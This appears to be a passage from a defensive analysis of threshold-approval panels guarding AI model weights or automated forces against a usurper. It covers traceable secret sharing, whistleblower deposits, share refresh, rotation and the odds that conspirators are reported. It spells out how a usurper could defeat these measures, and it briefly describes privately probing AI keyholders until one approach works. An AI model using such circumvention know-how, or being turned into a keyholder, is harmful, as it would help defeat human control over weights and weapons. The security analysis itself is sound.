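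Adding keyholders doesn't necessarily make bribery more expensive. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations governed by online votes, notes that a few bribes are enough when a few people hold most of the votes. But votes spread among many people can be cheaper to buy, because each holder has little to lose and little influence. Each of a hundred keyholders with a threshold of fifty-one might sell an approval for less than one of seven keyholders would, believing that a single approval won't matter.

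Buterin concedes that the same argument applies to Bitcoin, which had survived anyway, and suggests that its participants' altruism may be the reason. His bribe relies on nearly everyone doing whatever pays. On a panel that needs four approvals, four members who won't sell are enough to defeat the bribe.

### What the last recruit costs

If the usurper can't rely on promises, he has to pay in advance. Suppose that he recruits members one at a time, can prove to each who has already committed, and that everyone thinks each uncommitted colleague is 20% likely to join. Using the original values of 2, 3 and 10, the smallest payment that makes joining worthwhile is:

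| Colleagues already committed | Payment needed in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | None |

Recruiting the whole group costs about 18, compared with 35 if each recruit cost as much as the first. If members expected no uncommitted colleague to join, the first three would each demand 10, but the fourth would still cost nothing. The threshold remains four throughout because four people must knowingly act, but the fourth can be easier to win over than the first.

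The usurper may not need the proof. He could tell each of four members that the other three have already agreed. If they all believe him, each thinks her approval will complete the group, and his false claim becomes true once they all sign.

Letting the members see one another's decisions can also help him. Suppose the seven decide openly, one after another, and can't change their minds. Anyone who sees that three have joined will join, because her approval brings success. Someone who sees two joiners, with colleagues still to come, knows that if she joins, the next person will too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to the first, so all seven join for the reward alone. This assumes that everyone wants the reward, that everyone knows this about the others and that nobody reports the plot.

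A panel could reduce this effect by hiding each approval until all the members have decided. But members of a Byzantine protocol agree on a record by telling one another what they support, so a keyholder in Castro and Liskov's design can see three colleagues backing an illegal order before she votes. A panel could vote secretly on whether to allow an order, then use the open protocol only to record the result.

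Votes are hard to keep secret when the voters themselves may want to reveal them. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (Mouallem, Eyal and colleagues, 2026) describes alarms designed to be expensive to silence with bribes. Participants are meant to choose simultaneously, which normally means submitting a sealed choice and opening it later. But someone working with the briber can open hers early to prove to the others what she chose. One of the paper's designs therefore seals the choices inside trusted hardware that won't reveal them before a set time, even to the people who made them. If a panel voted this way, a member could still tell a colleague how she voted but couldn't prove it, so the usurper would have to find recruits who took one another's word.

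## Can cryptography make conspirators expose one another?

Conspirators have to trust one another, because any of them might later expose the rest. With ordinary secret sharing, though, a traitor has little evidence to offer. If three holders of the 3-of-5 key pool their shares, they get 11, as would any other three. An investigator who finds the number in the wrong hands can't tell who pooled their shares, and a conspirator who confesses has only her word against the others'. Several groups of cryptographers have tried to build schemes in which pooling shares leaves proof.

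### A hundred dollars for a share

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) opens with a hypothetical in which Alice has divided a secret among several servers and Trudy offers $100 online for each share. Bob, who runs one of the servers, would go bankrupt if Alice could sue him for selling, so Trudy has him run his share through a program that scrambles it into a form only her software can use. Even if Alice gets hold of everything Trudy collected, she can't prove that any of it came from Bob, because she created his share and could have scrambled it herself. Bob also has little reason to refuse, since Trudy learns nothing if he is the only seller, and he would miss out on $100 if many others are selling.

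Alice therefore needs a way to trace a seller and convince a judge. Bob needs protection too, since a dishonest Alice might accuse him falsely. Goyal and colleagues require that she can't produce valid evidence against an honest server even if all the other servers help her.

One solution is to put a random string of bits in Bob's share that Alice never sees. She keeps only a fingerprint of it, which anyone can calculate from the string but nobody can reverse. If she later shows a judge a string that matches the fingerprint, it must have leaked from Bob.

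Alice still has to extract the string from scrambled material. The scheme hides each bit of Bob's original share in his random string. To read a bit, one counts the ones at certain places in the string and checks whether the total is odd or even. The places depend on numbers that Alice has divided among all the servers. After a leak, she leaves Bob's scrambled contribution as it is, creates new shares for the other servers so that the places change, and runs Trudy's software again. Each run gives her a hint about whether one such total is odd or even. With enough hints she can work out the whole string, provided the software is right noticeably more than half the time.

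Alice needs both the software and what Trudy collected. She might get the latter from a police raid, or Trudy might have been working for her all along. That second possibility should worry any keyholder who receives an offer, because she can't tell a usurper's agent from an investigator. The scheme works only with a threshold of at least four, and it doesn't cover servers that run a joint calculation with the buyer instead of each submitting something separately. Goyal and colleagues present tracing as a deterrent and don't claim that it always works.

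### Questioning a sealed box

In 2024 Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem proposed a more practical version, whose shares are only twice as long as the secret. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) summarises the setting. A few keyholders, too few to use the key, put their shares into a box that gives out the secret once a buyer adds the missing ones. The tracer can't look inside the box and can only feed it shares and see what comes out.

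The 3-of-5 key shows how that can be enough. Suppose keyholders 1 and 2 have sold a box that needs one more share. The tracer feeds it keyholder 3's share, 16, and gets 11. Then she feeds it 15 and gets 10. The answer fell by 1 because the calculation gave the third share a weight of 1. That weight depends on whose shares are in the box. With the shares of keyholders 4 and 5, the answer would have fallen by 10, and with those of 1 and 5, by 3. The six possible pairs all give different results, so two queries identify the sellers. In the practical scheme, each keyholder's position on the curve is a long random number instead of 1 or 2, so finding that number is evidence against its owner.

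Sellers can build boxes that resist such questions. If the dealer has published data that lets anyone check a share, the box can use it to reject the 15. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by including dummy shares in the public record before anyone can build a box, so that the box can't distinguish them from real ones. Its prototype traced a box in about a quarter of a second for 32 parties and 78 seconds for 256, so computing time is no obstacle for a panel of seven.

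*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier work, and proposes stricter definitions and schemes that meet them. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for boxes that store earlier questions. Such a box could, for example, detect that it is receiving test shares and stop answering.

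Tracing now also works for rules more complicated than "any *t* of *n*", such as requiring two engineers and one trustee. Goyal, Jain and Partap cover such rules, as do Farràs and Guiot (2025) in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*. Another improvement matters more if the usurper is powerful, because he could bribe or dismiss the single tracer who held the private key in earlier schemes. In the scheme of Dey and colleagues, a threshold number of keyholders trace the box together, and anyone can verify the result.

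### Why tracing stops at the threshold

These secret-sharing schemes catch only groups too small to reconstruct the secret. Once *t* holders cooperate, they can calculate the secret and hand it over without building a box. A secret such as the number 11 carries no mark of who calculated it, so a tracer has nothing to query. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan write that tracing becomes meaningless at that point, and *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which develops a quantum version of the idea, leaves out groups of that size for the same reason.

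For the panel with a 4-of-7 key, tracing therefore applies only while the usurper has bought up to three shares and is looking for the rest. That could still help, since someone buying shares from strangers may wait a long time for the last one. But tracing doesn't apply if he recruits four keyholders and brings them together in one room.

The prospects are better when a key decrypts a stream of messages, because a buyer then wants a program that will go on decrypting. A separate 2024 paper by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, shows how to trace such a program even when *t* or more keyholders built it. The general method gives the keyholders different keys and uses test messages that some of those keys can't open. Suppose keyholders 1, 2, 5 and 6 of our panel sell a program. It stops working as soon as the test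 messages exclude keyholder 1, which shows that her key is inside. If keyholder 3 had joined them, the program would still work when the messages excluded keyholder 1 and fail when they also excluded keyholder 2, so the tracer would identify keyholder 2 instead.

The keys need a special design, because with common threshold schemes any *t* keyholders can calculate everyone else's shares. In the 3-of-5 example, the three people who find the parabola also know the other two people's shares, and could sell those shares to frame them.

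Conspirators can avoid this kind of tracing by keeping the program and decrypting messages for buyers, shutting down if a request looks like a test. Boneh and colleagues think many buyers would dislike this arrangement because the conspirators see each message first and could use it themselves. A usurper who commands the conspirators has less reason to object to it.

The buyer may also be one of the keyholders, and Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited*, show that existing tracing methods are vulnerable when he is. A tracer that can name only one person whose key went into the program may name the buyer and leave the sellers hidden. *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* therefore proposes identifying several people. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, prove that with existing techniques, naming nearly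 all *t* culprits requires encrypted messages whose length grows at least in proportion to *t*. The added length is a burden for a committee of hundreds but hardly for a panel that needs four approvals.

None of this protects a single stored file, such as an AI model's weights, because the decrypted file contains no trace of who opened it.

### Proof that a conspirator can use

Conspirators who distrust one another can recover the secret by running a joint calculation in which each computer works on hidden inputs. The calculation reveals the secret but nobody's share, so afterwards none of the conspirators has any evidence against the others.

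*Secret sharing with snitching*, which Stefan Dziembowski and three colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to prevent this. Rebuilding the secret illegally requires calculations that are quick on one computer but impractical for several computers that hide their inputs from one another. One of the conspirators therefore has to do the calculations on her own machine, which gives her a proof that someone took part in an illegal reconstruction. She can send the proof to a judge, which may be a program on a blockchain that holds the keyholders' deposits and confiscates the culprit's.

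Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the scheme against conspirators who are also helped by a trusted go-between, such as another blockchain program. Their version also spares honest keyholders from running slow joint calculations. Both versions rely on the assumption that some work can't be divided among distrustful machines, so a faster method of joint calculation could undermine them.

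The other condition is that no large group of keyholders trust one another. If four members of our panel do, one of them can collect the shares on her laptop, rebuild the secret and delete the proof. A usurper will look for such a group first, among relatives, old comrades or people who owe him their careers. The list of links between keyholders that helps to find common causes is also a rough guide to who might trust whom. If the usurper needs one outsider to complete the group, she is the one at risk, because she gives up her share while the others keep the proof and could use it to blackmail her into staying.

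### Paying people to betray the plot

A designer can reward the person who provides the proof instead of improving the proof itself. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019), every keyholder leaves a deposit with an escrow service, which can be a program on a blockchain. If one keyholder reports that others have colluded, the service rewards her and takes everyone else's deposits.

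Suppose the seven members of the panel deposit 10 each, and a successful report earns 30 from the confiscated money. Four members pool their shares to sell the secret, and each expects to make 20. If the other three stay silent, Ann, one of the four, earns 30 by reporting instead of 20. If one of them is about to report, silence will cost her 10, so she should report first. Everyone can work this out beforehand, so no one should want to join. Yakira and colleagues call the conspirators' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which betrayal is the best choice whatever the others do.

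Confiscating everyone's deposit makes tracing unnecessary, because having the secret early is evidence that enough people pooled their shares, whoever they were. But the three uninvolved members also lose 10 each, which may make it hard to find people willing to serve. The reward also can't exceed 60 unless somebody adds money, so the scheme fails if each conspirator expects to gain more than that.

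Conspirators can also set their own penalties for reporting. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study protocols in which a conspirator publishes a cryptographic proof against her accomplices, and how the accomplices might prevent it. In what they call *smart collusion*, the conspirators coordinate through something like a blockchain program that punishes anyone who defects. Ann might have to deposit 50 with the program before the plot begins and forfeit it if anybody reports. Reporting would then earn her 30 but lose her the 50, as well as the 20 she gives up.

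Kelkar and colleagues prove that no protocol is secure against every such arrangement, even if reports are anonymous and identify all the conspirators. Anonymity doesn't protect Ann, because the conspirators can agree that they will all forfeit their money if anyone reports. But a designer can make the arrangement expensive. They constructed a protocol that needs only a small official deposit and still works when the conspirators' own deposits are roughly *t* times larger. On a panel that needs four approvals, official deposits of 10 would still work against private ones of about 40.

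This result is useful where money is the only leverage either side has. A usurper may also be able to threaten an informer's family or career, and no deposit limits such threats.

### Contradictory votes that identify the liars

Byzantine protocols can produce evidence against conspirators without requiring anyone to inform. Suppose the panel of seven, with its quorum of five, has accepted two contradictory versions of order 12. Any two quorums share at least three members, so at least three people signed both versions, which no honest member would do. Anyone who compares the two lists of signatures can therefore prove the guilt of at least three members without implicating an innocent one.

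Researchers call this property *accountable safety*. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) describes it as a guarantee that any two honest members with inconsistent records can extract a "certificate of guilt" from those records. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) uses the same test, and treats a member as an adversary if she has voted for two inconsistent records.

A corrupt member can also contradict herself less openly. She might announce that order 12 has enough support, then tell a new chair that she never saw any, so that the chair assigns number 12 to a different order. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined how much evidence different protocols leave in such cases. If every message in Castro and Liskov's protocol is signed, the two statements prove her guilt. In a panel of seven with no more than four corrupt members, the messages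 kept by a single honest member are then enough to prove the guilt of three culprits.

Small technical choices can remove this evidence. In another variant, some messages carry a code that both the sender and the recipient can produce. The recipient can trust the code, but she can't use it to prove anything to others because she could have made it herself. Sheng and colleagues show that even the records of every honest member aren't enough to identify a single culprit in this variant, though it is as secure as the signed one while no more than two members are corrupt.

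Making a panel harder to subvert can also make it harder to identify the members who subverted it. If messages always arrive on time, a panel of seven can use signatures to withstand three corrupted members instead of two. But Sheng and colleagues prove that if a protocol designed to withstand *f* corrupted members out of 2*f* + 1 fails, investigators can never be sure of identifying more than one culprit.

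Accountable safety would expose three corrupt members who hid a revocation from two honest ones, because the three would have supported both the revocation and a later request that ignored it. It doesn't apply to five members who openly pass an illegal order, since they have not contradicted themselves. Their signatures still identify them, unless the panel uses a threshold signature that looks the same as a single signer's. Sheng and colleagues assume instead that each combined signature includes a list of the signers.

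Such a list has a drawback for a panel that might face a coup, because anyone who knows which four members signed an order can work out which three refused. A usurper who wins would then know whom to punish. Cryptographers have designed signatures that hide the signers from the public but let a designated tracer identify them. With these signatures, a usurper could still get the list by controlling only the tracer.

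### The judge has to survive

Each of these schemes produces a proof, which deters people only if someone will act on it. It is reasonable to expect this when a company sells its customers' secrets, because the courts will still function afterward. But a usurper who succeeds may appoint the judges, pardon his recruits and arrest the person who brings the proof.

The joining game from earlier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Recruits gained 2 if the seizure succeeded, those who refused lost 3, and the penalty of 10 fell only on conspirators who failed. Suppose proof now exists against every recruit, and a court able to use it survives a successful seizure with probability p. A member who expects everyone else to join then gets 2 − 10p if she joins and loses 3 if she refuses, so joining is her better choice unless p is above 1/2. If the usurper could not punish those who refuse,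 she would refuse if p were above 1/5.

The penalty also has to outweigh the total value of the secrets a leak exposes. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, calculate how large it must be when a single leak keeps exposing secrets. Suppose that the panel's key protects secrets worth 1 unit a week for a year. If four members sell the key in the first week, the buyer gets 52 weeks of secrets, so the four must stand to lose 52 units between them, or 13 each. If the panel used a new key every week and nobody could leak a later one in advance, 0.25 each would be enough. When investigators trace only half of all leaks, the fines have to be twice as large.

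Changing the key can't cut off the gains from a stolen AI model or from seized power. If those gains continue indefinitely and people value later gains as much as early ones, no fixed penalty is enough. But people usually value later gains less. If recruits value each year of privilege 10% less than the year before, all the years together are worth ten times the first, so a large enough penalty is possible in theory. Few officials could leave a deposit that matched their share of a government, though a long prison sentence might be a large enough penalty.

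Deposits have one advantage over a sentence, which is that they could be confiscated even after a successful coup, because the blockchain program that holds the members' money doesn't depend on the courts of the country the usurper has taken over. But he could easily compensate his recruits from the treasury. A foreign court can also act after a coup, by seizing property abroad and making travel dangerous, but it can't reach anyone who stays at home.

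Proof also doesn't settle what a keyholder knew. The scheme of Goyal, Song and Srinivasan protects Bob from a lying dealer, but not from a thief who copies the share, including its string, from his server. A member misled by a false description of an order leaves the same signature as a recruit who understood the order. If the penalty followed automatically from the proof, as it does when a program enforces it, both would be punished. Panel members might reasonably refuse to serve on such terms, or hide mistakes they would otherwise have reported at once.

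The proof is most effective while the usurper still has work left to do. If conspirators steal an unrestricted model and the usurper needs months to prepare a seizure with it, the courts still function during that time, and a frightened recruit can take her proof to them. If the panel's signature starts a seizure by machines that act within minutes, there may be nobody left to receive the proof by the time she has second thoughts.

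## What changes when recruiting takes time and can be reported?

The theorems limit how many parties are corrupt, as though recruiting were already finished. But a usurper has to recruit members one conversation at a time. Meanwhile, members may leave the panel, the company may replace their shares, and someone he has approached may report him to an investigator. Cryptographers have studied in detail how the set of corrupt parties changes, but their models mostly don't include anyone who reports the recruiter.

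### When the adversary chooses its victims

Cryptographers classify adversaries by when they choose which parties to corrupt. A *static* adversary chooses before the protocol starts and cannot change its choice. An *adaptive* adversary chooses while the protocol runs, using what it has learned so far. A *mobile* adversary can also move from one party to another.

Suppose a company picks seven approvers at random from a hundred employees every morning. A static usurper must recruit people the day before and hope four of them are picked. An adaptive one waits for the names and then needs only four recruits, provided he can win them over before the evening.

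Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, introduced a model of faults that move through a network like a virus or worm. The adversary infects some machines in every round, and the defenders detect infected machines at the same rate. Every machine may eventually be infected, but only a limited fraction at any one time. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that the network can still compute correctly if the machines do enough redundant work.

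For a key that has to last for years, there is a large difference between limiting how many keyholders are ever corrupted and limiting how many are corrupted at any one time. Suppose an intruder has an independent 5% chance each year of getting into any given keyholder's laptop and copying her share of the panel's 4-of-7 key. Over ten years, he has a 29% chance of collecting at least four shares. If the panel cleaned the laptops and made all stolen shares worthless at the end of each year, he would have to collect four within a single year, and his chance of doing that at some point in the ten years would be about 0.2%.

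### New shares for an old secret

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how to make stolen shares useless without changing the secret. The keyholders add a second random curve to the one they already share. The second curve must be zero at x = 0, so the combined curve crosses the vertical axis at the same height as before.

The earlier 3-of-5 key had the curve 11 + 4x + 3x², modulo 17. Suppose the keyholders add 5x + 2x²:

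| Keyholder | Old share | 5x + 2x², modulo 17 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 use the same weights as before. Now 3×8 − 3×15 + 15 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17, so the secret hasn't changed.

Old and new shares can't be combined to recover the secret. Suppose a thief copied the shares of keyholders 1 and 2 before the refresh and that of keyholder 3 after it. He calculates 3×1 − 3×14 + 15 = −24, which is 10 modulo 17. He can't correct the result, because he doesn't know that keyholder 3's share changed by 16, and every other amount was equally likely. Even if he stole two shares in every period, he would learn nothing about the secret. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret has to last five years. Refreshing the shares every week cuts the time an attacker has to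 collect enough of them from five years to one week.

The second curve is the sum of random curves, one from each keyholder, as in distributed key generation, but here they all pass through zero. If one person chose the whole curve, she would know how everybody's share had changed. Each keyholder adds her points on these curves to her old share and erases everything except the result. A saboteur could contribute a curve that doesn't pass through zero. If it crossed the axis at 1, the secret would become 12 and the key would stop working.

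To prevent this, keyholders publish data similar to what protects against a bad dealer. Someone who contributed 5x + 2x² would raise 64 to the powers 5 and 2, modulo 103, and publish 93 and 79. Keyholder 3 checks that 93³ × 79⁹ equals 64¹⁶, which is 66. The formula has no factor for a constant term, so a curve that isn't zero at x = 0 fails the check. If the check fails, keyholder 3 broadcasts an accusation, and the accused has to reveal the point she sent and show that it matches her encrypted message. The others leave out the contribution of whichever of the two lied.

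A similar method replaces lost shares. Suppose keyholder 2 deletes her share, 15. If keyholders 1, 3 and 4 simply sent her their shares, she could work out the secret. So they jointly choose a random curve that is zero at x = 2, such as 11 + x + x². Each adds the curve's value at their own x to their share, and they send her the results, 4, 4 and 5. These lie on 5 + 10x + 6x², which gives her lost share, 15, at x = 2. At x = 0 it gives 5, from which she learns nothing about the secret, 11. The method needs enough surviving shares to reach the threshold, so it wouldn't have saved the IACR's first election, where all three trustees had to take part.

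Three conditions matter in practice. Keyholders have to erase their old shares, because three old shares from forgotten backups still reveal the secret, 11. The attacker must hold no more than *t* − 1 shares in any period, and a keyholder he controls during a refresh counts in both the period before it and the period after. Finally, Herzberg and colleagues assume that fewer than half the keyholders are corrupt in any period and that everyone shares a clock and a reliable broadcast channel.

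Later researchers relaxed the last of these. *APSS* (Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse) presents a refresh protocol that doesn't depend on timing, because an attacker who can delay messages might otherwise disrupt the refresh. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) studies refreshing when most of the parties are corrupt. That would matter to our panel if it raised its threshold from four to five, since it would then want to keep the key secret even if four of its seven members were corrupt.

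### Disloyal people receive the new share too

Refreshing the shares works against an intruder because someone can remove him. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the adversary is "removable", for example by restarting the machine. A restart can't undo a person's agreement to help the usurper. If four members of the panel have agreed to help, each receives a new share along with everyone else, and the four can use the key as easily as before.

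The protocol's accusations don't help either, because they identify only people who break its rules. A recruit can contribute correct curves every week for years until the usurper needs her.

Refreshing the shares does force a usurper to have all his recruits at the same time. Suppose one member sells her share in January, regrets it in February and refuses to help any further. The usurper still has her share, but a refresh makes it useless, and he has to win her over again.

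Refreshing also creates a new position of trust. Herzberg and colleagues leave restarts and replacements to the "system management", which installs the right programs and the public keys that keyholders use to recognise one another. They consider this a minimal level of trust because the managers never see a secret. But if a dishonest manager could replace a keyholder's public key with his own and announce that she had lost her share, he might receive the replacement share himself. If he did this four times, he would have the panel's key. The search for the smallest sufficient group should therefore include the people who can change the list of public keys.

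### Rotating the keyholders

If the danger is a disloyal person, the company can change who holds the shares instead of changing the shares themselves. In its notes on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft standard, NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

Suppose ten employees are authorised to approve privileged actions, two of them are colluding, and the company assigns a random pair each day. There are 45 possible pairs, so the two will serve together on about one day in 45, and they are 99.6% likely to do so at least once in a year of 250 working days. Rotation delays them, which helps if somebody is likely to notice them in the meantime or if they are in a hurry. It doesn't help much against a patient pair who need only one day together.

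The draft's custodian requirement means fewer people rotate through operations on the weights. If the company has three custodians, a usurper who has recruited one can expect her to be on duty about a third of the time.

Rotating the panel gives a usurper more people to approach than a fixed panel would, because over several years many more people hold shares and learn how the safeguard works. The panel should refresh its shares at every handover, so that former members' shares become useless.

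### Drawing the panel by lot

A random draw makes it harder for the usurper to know whom to recruit. Suppose that a hundred people are eligible, the usurper has recruited ten of them, and a draw picks a panel of seven, which needs four approvals to act. He controls the panel if the draw picks at least four of his recruits, which has a probability of about 0.16%. But he needs only one such draw, and his recruits will tell him when it happens. If the company holds a new draw on each of 250 working days, the probability that at least one gives him control is about 33%.

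| Recruits among the 100 | Chance of four or more in one draw | Chance of this at least once in 250 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 33% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 99.9% |

With monthly draws, the probability that the ten recruits would control a panel at some point in the year is only 1.9%. But the usurper would have a month to approach the people on each panel, so frequent draws protect a company better against an adaptive usurper but less well against a large hidden group.

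Raising the threshold to five cuts the chance that ten hidden recruits control at least one of 250 panels from 33% to 1.6%. But three recruits can then block a panel, and about 2% of draws will include at least three of the ten. That may be a good tradeoff if a blocked order can wait a day for a new panel.

These figures hold only if the usurper can't influence the draw and learns the result no sooner than anyone else. If he sees the names a week early, he is back to recruiting four people.

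### Who chooses the replacements

Rotation is dangerous if the usurper appoints the new members. Suppose the chief executive fills one seat on the panel of seven every three months. Within a year he can put four of his own people on it. He doesn't have to ask any of them to do anything wrong before then, so nobody would have anything to report. A fixed panel whose members he can't remove would be safer, even though he would have years to try to corrupt them.

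When a group replaces keyholders, it is also convenient to change other settings, such as the delay that Drift's council gave up before the theft. Members should therefore approve a replacement under the same rules as a change to the threshold.

Bettinger and colleagues propose choosing vote counters by a random draw that everyone can check. Such a draw stops the chief executive from choosing the panel, but he can still influence who is eligible. If he has hired 40 of the 100 people in the pool for their loyalty, a single draw has a 28% chance of giving them four or more seats. Including people from several organisations, each of which chooses its own candidates, limits how many loyalists he can place in the pool.

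### Keyholders who report an approach

So far the usurper has recruited people without anyone noticing, which is how corruption works in most of the formal models. The adversary takes over a party, and the honest parties don't find out unless the corrupt one misbehaves in front of them. Ostrovsky and Yung partly depart from this by assuming that defenders find infected machines as fast as the virus spreads, but even in their model no machine refuses the virus and raises the alarm.

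Trying to recruit a person is itself a risk. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes two researchers on accounting fraud who point out that a conspiracy is more likely to be detected because a conspirator, or "someone who has been approached to join", may report it.

Suppose the usurper approaches the seven keyholders one after another. Each accepts with probability 0.4, refuses but says nothing with probability 0.4, and reports him with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A single report ends the plot. He succeeds with four recruits if the fourth acceptance comes before any report, and he may meet quiet refusals on the way:

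- on the fourth approach, with probability 0.4⁴ = 0.0256
- on the fifth, with probability 4 × 0.4⁵ = 0.0410
- on the sixth, with probability 10 × 0.4⁶ = 0.0410
- on the seventh, with probability 20 × 0.4⁷ = 0.0328

The multipliers count the orders in which the quiet refusals can occur. The total is 0.14. If the people who would have reported him refused quietly instead, the probability of a quiet refusal would rise to 0.6. He would then succeed whenever at least four of the seven accepted, which has a probability of 0.29.

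| Approvals needed | Success if 20% report | Success if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 58% |
| 4 | 14% | 29% |
| 5 | 6% | 10% |

A model with silent corruption is therefore too pessimistic about panels of people, by a factor of about two on these invented figures. The gap grows when the usurper has more people to choose from. If nobody reports, he can keep asking until four accept, which is almost certain with a hundred candidates. If 20% report, each acceptance he needs comes before a report two times in three. His chance of recruiting four people before anyone reports him is then at most (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, however many candidates he has. Powell worried about adding keyholders because every added unit can fail, but reporting limits that danger.

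Reporting also makes a random draw more effective. A usurper who needs ten recruits in the pool has a less than 2% chance of winning ten of these races, and he then still needs a lucky draw. Rotation has a similar effect. If two of his four recruits leave the panel before he acts, he needs six acceptances in all, and his chance of getting them without a report is at most 9%.

Getting the quiet refusers to report would help most. A clear duty to report and a safe way to do it might persuade most of them. If half of those approached then reported and only a tenth refused quietly, the usurper's chance of getting four recruits would fall from 14% to 4%. The company could also have investigators pose as recruiters, so that keyholders would know they might be failing a test if they didn't report an approach.

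A capable usurper would try to break several of the calculation's assumptions. He will start with friends instead of approaching people at random, and with hints that he can later deny. If careful choice raises the chance of acceptance to 0.7 and lowers the chance of a report to 0.05, he gets his four recruits 71% of the time. His choice of whom to approach matters more than anything else in the calculation, which is a reason to put people on the panel whom no likely usurper knows well.

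A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. If half the reports go to a security department that the usurper runs and that suppresses them, his chance of success rises from 14% to 20%. If they all go there, it is 29%, the same as if nobody had reported. Even an honest investigator may not believe a keyholder who has no proof, though a recruit who agreed and then changed her mind might have the kind of cryptographic proof that some secret-sharing schemes provide.

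The usurper could approach all seven at once and send the order the same evening. If the investigator needs a week, the reports come too late to stop the usurper, whose chance is again 29%. A delay between approval and execution gives the investigator time to act on the reports.

AI keyholders weaken the argument further. Someone with a copy of the model can try thousands of approaches on it in private, where it has nobody to report to, and then use only the one that works. The seven probabilities also stop being independent if several keyholders are copies of one model, since an approach that persuades one is likely to persuade the rest.

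### How long conspirators keep quiet

Recruits who have accepted can still give the plot away later. The best-known attempt to calculate this risk is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that faking the moon landings, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret. He assumed that each conspirator has the same small probability *p* of exposing the plot in a year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. With *N* conspirators, the probability of exposure within *t* years is

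L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the *N* leaks in a given year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that were exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it was exposed. For PRISM, he used six years and 30,000 people, the agency's whole staff. This gives a *p* of about 4 in a million per person per year, the lowest of his three estimates. The FBI estimate is sixty times higher. Even at the lowest estimate, a plot can have only about 2,500 members if its risk of exposure is to stay under 5% for five years.

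The result favors a usurper. With four recruits, the formula gives a 0.016% chance of exposure in ten years under the lowest estimate and about 1% under the highest. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross (2022) makes the general point that arguments of this kind can't rule out small conspiracies that need no further members, and four keyholders are a very small conspiracy. Grimes thinks lasting secrets probably last because few people know them.

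These percentages are much lower than the 20% in the approach calculation because they measure something else. Grimes counts people who are already in on the secret, and many of the employees he counts may have thought they were doing an ordinary job. The approach calculation concerns keyholders who have just heard a stranger propose a coup. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) quotes Machiavelli's observation that many conspiracies were "revealed and crushed in their very beginning", which is when the approaches take place.

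The estimate of *p* is also weak because it rests on secrets that came out. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, argues that nobody can know what fraction of conspiracies are exposed, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. If most do, the true *p* is lower than Grimes's. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may bias the figure upwards, but says his other choices push it down. Most of the NSA's staff probably didn't know about PRISM. If only 300 of them did, his method would give a *p* a hundred times higher, and four conspirators would run a 1.6% risk of exposure over ten years. So the estimate could be far too high or far too low, and the formula is more useful for comparing plots than for predicting what will happen to one.

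The original formula was wrong when the number of conspirators changes, and Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it with one that adds up the risk over each period. Suppose each recruit has a 5% chance of leaking per year, which is a generous assumption for the defenders. A usurper who adds one recruit at the start of each year for four years has a 38% chance of exposure by the end of the fourth. If he recruits all four at once, a month before he acts, his risk from leaks is 1.5%. He therefore does better to recruit late and quickly, so the defenders' best chance to catch him is when he approaches recruits.

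Hagen adds that exposure doesn't always defeat a conspiracy, since many need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. He suggests the propaganda for the Iraq war as a possible example, because the view that it had been orchestrated became widely accepted too late to have much effect. A usurper who needs four signatures to take command of an automated force needs his recruits to keep quiet only until the machines have received their orders.
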